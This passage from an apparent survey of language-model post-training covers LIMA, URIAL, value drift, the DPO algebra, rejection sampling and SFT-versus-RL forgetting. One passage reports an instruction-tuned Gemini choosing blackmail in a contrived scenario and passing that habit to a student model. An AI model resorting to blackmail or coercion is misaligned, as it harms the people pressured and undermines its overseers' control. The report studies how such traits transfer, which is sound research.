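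LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Its training set had included just 13 such prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that an unlucky sample during generation or an adversarial prompt could often produce a weak answer.

### Three examples, or no instructions at all

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They used Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained with both instruction tuning and RLHF, to answer 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

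The remaining tokens were mostly about style and safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model was already likely to produce the name "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Two other chat models that had instruction tuning but no RLHF showed a similarly small share of changed tokens, often the same words, so on this measure at least, RLHF had no distinctive effect.

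However, the measure makes the models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues text that the chat model has already written. For example, once the chat model has written "sorry", even a base model can finish the refusal. In a 200-token answer, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and one of them can decide whether the model helps or refuses.

Lin and colleagues then tried to replace tuning with a prompt. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens of text before the user's question, made up of a description of a good assistant and three example exchanges. GPT-4 graded the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded them for safety. The table gives average scores out of 5.

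| Base model | With a plain template | With URIAL | Tuned version from the same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (with RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (instruction tuning only) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (with RLHF) |

The result was less general than it looked. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the comparison with more models on MT-Bench, a test that includes a follow-up question. On the first question, URIAL matched official tuning only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, the two models for which Lin and colleagues had already reported success. It did significantly worse on the follow-up, perhaps because its examples contain no follow-up questions. Lin and colleagues expected that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

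An and Kim (2024), in *Response Tuning*, kept the training but removed the instructions. In the notation of the instruction-tuning loss, they dropped the prompt $x$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The model therefore learns what an assistant's answers look like without seeing the instructions that prompted them. At test time it receives instructions as usual. An and Kim tried this with four base models and three sets of responses, including LIMA's. Human raters found 84% of answers acceptable for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and 90% for the larger Gemma-2-9B.

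Models tuned without instructions still performed worse. After correction for length, GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of ordinary instruction-tuned models only 38% to 40% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.6% after response tuning and 51.0% after instruction tuning on the same data. But the response-tuning data didn't pair answers with requests, so most of the ability to connect the two must have come from pretraining.

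URIAL and response tuning only partly support this view. If a prompt of about a thousand tokens can do much of what instruction tuning does, then the model's behavior comes mostly from pretraining rather than from instruction tuning.

### Where a model's stances come from

Testing the second claim requires measuring the same behaviour before and after each stage. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* for the positions models take on contested topics. They used two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, between three and eight billion parameters, and saved copies of the models throughout training.

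They tuned each base model on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of tasks and answers written by a model. They then applied three preference methods: PPO, DPO and SimPO (a relative of DPO that needs no reference model). The preference comparisons came from two popular public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

To measure models' values, Bhatia and colleagues assembled 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of them checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o's classification 92% of the time. The "drift" is the change in a topic's average from the start of a training stage to its end.

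Instruction tuning changed the models' stances early and sometimes by a lot. On immigration, tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and the change was essentially complete after 9% of the training steps. Tuning the same model on Alpaca barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets differed in the same way. In a sample of relevant examples, 72% of WildChat's answers were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

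The preference stages usually changed less. The table shows the largest drift in any of the three stances after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal or no drift. That seems too strong for climate change, where SimPO had a larger effect than Alpaca had on immigration. But none of these effects is as large as WildChat's.

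One reason is that the comparisons contained little information about values. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or writing style. A reward model can't learn to favour a stance from pairs in which both answers take it.

The researchers therefore built comparisons that did differ in values. For 9,453 prompts, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the data always marked the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing answer. When the supporting answers were preferred, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 towards supporting immigration in Llama-3-3B, which was larger than the drift towards neutrality from WildChat. SimPO produced a drift of 0.15, and PPO produced none. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards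 opposition, because opposing answers had been unlikely after instruction tuning.

So preference optimisation can change a model's values substantially if the comparisons favour different values. PPO's result needs another explanation, since PPO used the same data as DPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute it to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the instruction-tuned model, and they found larger drifts when they weakened the penalty. Instruction tuning therefore had the most influence partly because developers usually choose settings and data that preserve its effects.

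A test on much larger models gives the view its best recent support. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had been through only pretraining and Gemini's instruction tuning, without the later stages. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, cheating on a programming task, and 50,000 prompts from real users.

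The instruction-tuned models behaved much like the production models throughout, which the team had not expected. They caution that the result may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The result also covers only safety-related behaviour, so it does not show that the two kinds of model are equally capable or that users would like them equally well.

### Preference training at second hand

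Many of these experiments train on answers from models that had already been through RLHF. WildChat's answers, for example, come from GPT-3.5, and Bhatia and colleagues trace the dataset's neutrality to that model's tendency to give neutral, refusal-style answers. When Llama-3-3B became more neutral by imitating WildChat, it was copying behaviour that GPT-3.5 may have learned in preference training. An and Kim used a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, which was also trained with RLHF.

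Even URIAL, which changes no parameters, uses the results of RLHF. Lin and colleagues wrote its three examples in the style of ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, a numbered list and a summary. They suggest that ChatGPT uses so many lists because its reward model was trained on the preferences of people who liked them.

LIMA is a cleaner case because people wrote its answers, but human preferences helped select them. For Stack Exchange, Zhou and colleagues took the top answer to each question and required a score of at least 10 from the site's voters. Those votes are a kind of preference data, used to choose demonstrations rather than to train a reward model.

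Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?*, a follow-up from the same Gemini team, shows how readily such traits pass from one model to another. It examines odd habits of instruction-tuned Gemini, including doubting that the year is 2026 and choosing blackmail in a contrived scenario. The team tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The tuned model had both habits when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but neither when the answers were those already in Olmo's data, which came from other models.

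In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the confusion about the year, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's eliminated it. The team concludes that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher model has it, for instance through reinforcement learning. The experiment doesn't show how much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour came from reinforcement learning.

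A developer with access to a well-trained teacher may get most of the desired behaviour by training a model to imitate it, and can reasonably skip some training stages. This success does not show that instruction tuning could have produced the behaviour without those stages, because the teacher's developer may have used them.

### Style without accuracy

Imitating a strong model is also a poor way to acquire its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on tens of thousands of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitator did resemble ChatGPT in style. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, so did 13% of the untuned LLaMA's answers, 81% of the imitator's, and 83% of second answers from ChatGPT itself.

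On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before it was tuned to imitate ChatGPT broadly and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Tuning on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of the same type raised the score to 27, so imitation can improve a narrow skill. Broad imitation mainly taught the models to sound correct, and they also learned ChatGPT's caution and refusals. This suggests that imitation transfers a model's style of responding more easily than its factual knowledge.

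As Gudibande and colleagues say, these results support the idea that pretraining supplies the knowledge. But the results also cast doubt on some of the evidence for the view, because LIMA and URIAL relied on overall judgements by people or models. If raters can mistake a confident answer for a correct one, a model can do well in such comparisons even if it never gained the relevant ability or has lost it.

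In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy answered 14.7% of GSM8K problems correctly, and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems using the LIMA paper's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time.

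The researchers also tuned models on increasing numbers of examples. Formatting mistakes nearly stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling. Accuracy on mathematics, coding and multi-step questions followed a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by roughly the same factor.

This is strong evidence against the idea that tuning teaches only style, but not against instruction tuning, because all the improvement came from imitating more demonstrations. If anything, the study shows that instruction tuning contributes more than LIMA claimed.

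### How much post-training adds

Much of this dispute turns on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a length. Given a model with parameters $\theta$, the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that level:

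$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters, and its length includes all of them. If a short program makes a base model good at mathematics, the model must already contain most of what the task requires. Nobody can calculate the true minimum length, so the researchers tried many methods and recorded the shortest programs they found.

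The untuned models answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems correctly. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of one image, raised it to 78.4%. The researchers count this as support for the hypothesis. They answer Raghavendra and colleagues by arguing that a little information may be enough for good performance even if the best possible performance takes much more.

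They also compared base models with the same models after full post-training. For SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter open model, the best score any of their programs reached rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on a test of following precise instructions. Some of the gain may reflect practice on similar problems, because SmolLM3's post-training had included the training data for both tests. And since "post-training" covers every stage after pretraining, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from demonstrations and how much from preferences.

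Two narrower tests also find the hypothesis partly right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) adjusted only the last layer of a base model, which reproduced the tuned model's safety and low toxicity but not its performance on mathematics or TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that changing the last layer is neither the shortest nor the most effective way to adapt a model, so failing to reproduce an ability this way does not prove that tuning added it. *Represented but misread* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis holds for how models represent a text internally but not for the models as a whole. In some models, including Gemma 3, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model answers.

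Lambert accepts part of the hypothesis. He thinks the base model determines most of a final model's potential, and compares it to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Most teams start the year with a new chassis, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics and other systems around it. But he objects to the idea that a few examples can bring out the base model's potential. He argues that a few thousand may be enough to improve scores on chat benchmarks, but that these gains don't always carry over to harder abilities.

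Lambert concludes that the idea of post-training as drawing out existing abilities will probably hold only for recipes that use little compute, not for the most compute-intensive models. His main argument concerns the scale of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that popularised reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, used 147,000 GPU-hours for that stage, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. By 2026, single experiments on how to scale up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

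The amount of compute can't settle the question by itself, because a search that uses a lot of it may still end in something the base model could almost do. The growth Lambert describes is also mostly in training on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, rather than in learning from human comparisons. His argument counts against the claim that a few demonstrations are enough, but it gives little reason to think that human preferences supply what is missing.

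## The view that both solve one optimisation problem

The first two views differ on how much each stage contributes, but in both, imitating demonstrations and learning from preferences are different kinds of training. In a third view, they are the same kind, because instruction tuning and the preference stages of RLHF change the same probabilities by nearly the same formula and differ mainly in their data.

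The algebra behind this view is short and mostly correct, but a difference in data can still matter a great deal. Experiments from 2025 suggest that it affects how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks and how much it forgets.

### Imitation as reinforcement learning

Training moves a model's parameters in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which some quantity rises fastest. Given a demonstration $y^*$ for a prompt $x$, instruction tuning follows $\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x)$, which makes that response more likely. Reinforcement learning follows the policy gradient,

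$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

Here the policy writes a response $y$ itself, and the step makes $y$ more likely in proportion to its reward.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the instruction-tuning gradient in this form. The reward is 1 if the response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, divided by the response's probability:

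$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \right] = \pi(y^* \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{\pi(y^* \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x).$$

All other responses contribute nothing, and the demonstration's probability cancels.

Dividing by the demonstration's probability makes up for how rarely the policy would write it by chance. In the Paris example, the whole response had a probability of 2% before training, so the policy would write it about once in 50 attempts. Dividing by 0.02 multiplies the reward by 50 on that one occasion, so the average step is as large as if the policy had written the demonstration every time. For an answer of several hundred tokens, the probability is so small that the policy would practically never write it. Instruction tuning can still train on such an answer because someone has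 already supplied it.

So the equation shows that two average directions are equal, but it doesn't give a practical way to train. It also uses "reward" more loosely than usual. A reward normally depends only on the prompt and the response, but this one depends on the model's current probabilities and shrinks as the model learns.

Reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward maximises the probability of the demonstration, while instruction tuning maximises the logarithm of that probability. The two objectives have the same best policy for a single prompt, but they weight improvements differently across many prompts. Raising one demonstration's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 improves the instruction-tuning objective as much as raising another's from 0.4 to 0.8. Under the exact-match reward, the second change improves the objective 400 times as much as the first.

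Wu and colleagues blame the division for instruction tuning's poor performance on unfamiliar problems, but they overstate the problem when they argue that it produces excessively large gradients for demonstrated tokens to which the model gives a low probability. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient with respect to its logit (the network's raw score for it, before conversion to a probability) is $1 - p$, which never exceeds 1.

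Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which changes this gradient to $p(1 - p)$. A token with probability 0.5 then gets a gradient of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and one with probability 0.01 gets about 0.01 instead of 0.99, so the model learns little from tokens in the demonstration that it gives a very low probability.

The remedy worked well on mathematics. After training on 100,000 worked solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average across five tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary instruction tuning and to 31.6% with the remedy. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder tests, ordinary tuning lowered the score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while the remedy raised it to 27.1%. Llama-3.2-3B, which started at an average of only 1.2%, reached 3.2% with ordinary tuning and 4.7% with the remedy. This pattern suggests that the remedy works best when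 the model already has much of the skill, because a method that ignores surprising tokens is poorly suited to teaching a model outputs to which it assigns very low probability.

### Preferences without a reward model

The connection also runs the other way, from preferences towards imitation. Rearranging the formula for the best RLHF policy, as before, gives the reward in terms of that policy and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

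$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid computing it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it is the same for both responses and cancels. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response, the first logarithm in the formula above. The difference is then

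$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta\, \big[ \rho^*(y_w) - \rho^*(y_l) \big].$$

The right-hand side depends only on probabilities that language models can compute. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi$, which turns each $\rho^*$ into a log-ratio $\rho$ for that policy. They then put the difference into the reward model's loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta\, \big[ \rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l) \big] \Big).$$

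This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces the two preference stages with one, and the policy doesn't have to generate any responses during training.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratios for the preferred and rejected responses are $+2$ and $-3$. The policy then makes the preferred response about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, so the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the prediction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

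The training step, which moves against the gradient of the loss, shows what DPO has in common with imitation. It follows

$$\beta\, \sigma(-\text{margin})\, \big[ \nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the instruction-tuning gradient for the preferred response. The second is the same kind of gradient for the rejected response with its sign reversed, which pushes the model away from that response. The factor in front, which sets the size of the step, is 0.05 at the start of training and 0.038 in the worked example. It would be 0.062 if the log-ratios were swapped, so that the policy ranked the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

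Because DPO also pushes the model away from rejected responses, it can reduce the loss while making the preferred response less likely, which imitation does not do. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so $-1$ for the preferred response and $-6$ for the rejected one give the same loss as $+2$ and $-3$, even though the first pair makes both responses less likely than under the reference model.

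DPO also needs a starting model. Rafailov and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model where they had one, and otherwise trained one to imitate the preferred responses. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarisation and answering single messages.

In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) use a version of DPO in which the preferred response is a demonstration and the rejected one comes from the model. They show that its gradient is the sum of an imitation term (weighted instruction tuning) and a reinforcement learning term (REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, with a negative reward).

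### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling also combines instruction tuning and RLHF. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and developers fine-tune the model on the best ones. The loss is the same as in instruction tuning, but the demonstrations are the model's own highest-scoring answers.

In the earlier example, the model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and they score 0, 1 and 2. If developers keep every response that scores at least 1, the model learns to imitate a distribution that gives the second response 0.75 and the third 0.25. This removes the first response and leaves the relative frequencies of the other two unchanged.

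Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that this is the smallest change that eliminates rejected responses. Write $p$ for the original distribution, $A$ for the probability that $p$ produces an acceptable response, and $q_{\text{RS}}$ for the distribution after rejection sampling. For any distribution $q$ that produces only acceptable responses,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{RS}}) - \log A.$$

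The second term is fixed, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $q_{\text{RS}}$. In the example, $A = 0.4$ and the divergence is 0.92. Demonstrations that always gave the third response would also eliminate the rejected one, but they would move the model much further, to a divergence of 2.30.

Fine-tuning a model on its own highest-scoring answers comes closer to reinforcement learning the more often the model writes new ones. If it writes them only once, before training, the procedure is instruction tuning on a dataset the model wrote. Methods such as STaR and RAFT repeat the cycle over several rounds. If the model writes new answers before every update and each is scored only as right or wrong, fine-tuning on the right ones is the same as REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

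### Two claims of containment

In the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use Wu and colleagues' identity to argue that instruction tuning is a special case of reinforcement learning. They conclude that training with both objectives reduces to the reinforcement learning objective. Their argument depends on the unusual reward that changes with the model's own probabilities. Their shared objective also includes a KL penalty, which ordinary instruction tuning does not have.

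Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, argue for containment in the opposite direction. They treat pretraining, instruction tuning and suitable forms of reinforcement learning as maximum likelihood, which means making a set of training texts as probable as possible. Their argument uses a method called MaxRL, which maximises the logarithm of the success rate. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ correctly, then

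$$\nabla \log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \;\big|\; y \text{ is correct} \big].$$

The right-hand side is the instruction-tuning gradient averaged over the model's own correct answers. If only the demonstration counts as correct, this becomes ordinary instruction tuning.

Song and colleagues use this result to train on all the sources at once. In their system, a correct answer gets a weight of one divided by the model's success rate on that prompt, and a wrong answer gets zero. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on web text, worked solutions to logic puzzles, and its own checked answers to new puzzles. The best mixed runs ended more accurate than the best staged run, which used the sources one after another, although the staged runs were more accurate at some intermediate compute budgets. Mixing also preserved general abilities better.

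This is a practical result, but it covers only part of RLHF. The experiments used small models and answers that a program could check, with no human comparisons. The shared loss also doesn't allow negative weights, so it cannot directly represent DPO's push away from a rejected response.

If reinforcement learning and imitation each contain the other, containment is little help in choosing between them. In another survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore classify methods by where their training text comes from. On-policy methods, such as PPO, train on responses from the current model. Off-policy methods, which include instruction tuning and standard DPO, train on text from other sources. On this classification, DPO has more in common with instruction tuning than with the reinforcement learning it was designed to replace.

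### When the equivalence should hold and doesn't

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest mathematical case that both methods solve one optimisation problem, but it also reports an experiment that contradicts its prediction. It proves that training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as fitting the policy to the comparisons directly. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and a reward model and policy that can express the same set of preferences. With a reference model, it also assumes that the policy can represent the best solution.

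An intuitive argument also supports the result. Everything a reward model learns comes from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Responses that the policy generates and the reward model scores add no new human judgements.

To test the prediction, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open models, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained some with ordinary DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons. For others, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting point. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair for DPO. Both groups used the same optimiser and settings, so only the data differed.

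The models trained on their own summaries did better, although the theory predicts a tie. GPT-4o, as judge, favoured them by a roughly constant 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the number of human comparisons. A model already trained with ordinary DPO also improved after a further round of training on its own summaries, without any new human data.

The researchers tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the training data with additional prompts barely helped, so the advantage did not seem to come from more samples. It also persisted when all the comparisons came from a narrow set of responses. They found the most support for the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and optimising against it restricts the search to policies that do well under such rules, whereas DPO has to learn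 directly how to write.

This explanation predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging becomes as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, where there is little to plan, the advantage shrank to at most about one percentage point. It also vanished when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out, so judging is no easier than writing in this case.

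These results make the explanation plausible, but they come from one task and one family of models. Swamy and colleagues call it the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. If they are right, comparisons are most useful for tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can produce one.

### Two directions of one divergence

The two objectives also differ in where the policy $\pi$ appears when they are written as KL divergences. Minimising the average loss on demonstrations is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{demo}} \,\|\, \pi)$, where $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution that produced them. As the derivation of the best policy showed, maximising the KL-penalised reward is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Lambert explains that the first, called forward KL, averages over samples from the target, while the second, called reverse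 KL, averages over samples from the policy.

If the two targets were identical and the policy could match them perfectly, both divergences would be zero for the same policy. When a perfect match is impossible, minimising each divergence leads to a different compromise. Suppose the target gives two good answers a probability of 0.495 each and a bad one 0.01, and the choice is between these two imperfect policies.

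| Policy | First good answer | Second good answer | Bad answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL favours the broad policy because it heavily penalises missing a good answer. Reverse KL favours the narrow one because it penalises giving answers that have low probability under the target. Instruction tuning therefore tends to produce more varied answers than reinforcement learning, but also more errors.

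### Wrong answers

Instruction tuning has no wrong answers to learn from, so negative examples are an obvious candidate for what reinforcement learning adds. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, split the policy gradient into the parts that come from right and wrong answers. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the gradient is

$$p(1 - p)\,\big( g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{wrong}} \big),$$

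where $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average values of $\nabla \log \pi$ over right and wrong answers. Instruction tuning replaces the model's right answers with a demonstration and drops the negative term.

On average, a model that learns from all its own answers moves in the same direction as one that learns only from its correct answers. Because probabilities sum to one, $p\, g_{\text{right}} + (1 - p)\, g_{\text{wrong}} = 0$, and substituting this into the formula leaves $p\, g_{\text{right}}$. Wrong answers can still make the estimate of this direction less noisy when there are only a few samples. The result requires that the answers come from the current model, so it does not apply to DPO on a fixed dataset.

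Because of the factor $p$, the reinforcement learning gradient is zero if the model never succeeds. With a success rate of 1%, eight attempts have only about an 8% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A model that rarely or never succeeds still learns something from a demonstration.

Wen and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Their method imitates expert solutions but multiplies the loss on each question by the model's failure rate on that question, estimated from two attempts. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.4% before training, 52.2% after ordinary instruction tuning and 57.4% after instruction tuning with the weighting. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question reached 59.4%. Some of the harm from imitation therefore seems to come from training the model on problems it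 can already solve.

### Learning a rule or a habit

The best-known experiments on what models learn from imitation and reinforcement learning use verifiable rewards, not human preferences, so they are good evidence about these training methods but only indirect evidence about RLHF.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks whose rules they could change. In a card game, the model had to write an equation that used four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rule. Each task had a text version and one with images.

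The table shows success under the new rules, as the share of card games won and of navigation steps correct.

| Task | Starting model | After more instruction tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Imitation made the model worse at every variant, and reinforcement learning made it better. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is so steep that the model probably kept answering with compass directions, which would be more a failure to change its output format than a loss of spatial reasoning. On the card game, reinforcement learning gained only about three percentage points.

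The title also makes instruction tuning sound more dispensable than the experiments suggest. Chu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from an instruction-tuned model, and found that instruction tuning was needed to make the output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

Small models trained on a stronger model's answers can reason better than those trained with reinforcement learning, according to earlier work cited in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text. The paper looks for the cause of the generalisation gap in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the examples. This fits the unifying view because filtering changes what the model imitates but keeps the imitation loss.

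### What the model forgets

Training a model on a new task can damage abilities it already had, as when plain PPO worsened InstructGPT's reading comprehension. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much forgetting imitation and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. With reinforcement learning, the old abilities stayed nearly constant as the new skill improved. With imitation, improving the new skill caused substantial forgetting, most of all when that skill was mathematics.

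Next they tested whether negative examples or on-policy data explained the difference, using four methods on the science questions.

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Elsewhere | Instruction tuning | SimPO |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a simpler variant of PPO that scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The two methods in the top row behaved alike and forgot little. SimPO forgot about as much as instruction tuning, even though it also learned from wrong answers. So forgetting depended on the source of the answers, not on whether a method learned from wrong ones.

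Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model. Many different policies can solve a new task, and a model that learns from its own answers tends to find one close to where it started. Training on demonstrations can move it towards a distant one. To test the idea thoroughly with less compute than a language model needs, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so many solutions were equally good. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier.

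In this small network, the KL divergence from the original model on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method the researchers used. For the language models, it accounted for 71%. The researchers also worked out which correct labels would change the small network least. When they trained it to imitate those labels, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Training a network to imitate the answers of one that had been through reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off as reinforcement learning.

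These two results are among the best evidence for the unifying view. With the right data, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning. But that data was easy to find only because the task was so simple. For a language model, the practical way to get answers close to its own is to have it generate them.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in larger models. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer knowledge questions (MMLU) or solve arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). The imitation data consisted of correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives, in percentage points, the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, which include mathematics and safety tests. A negative drop is a slight improvement.

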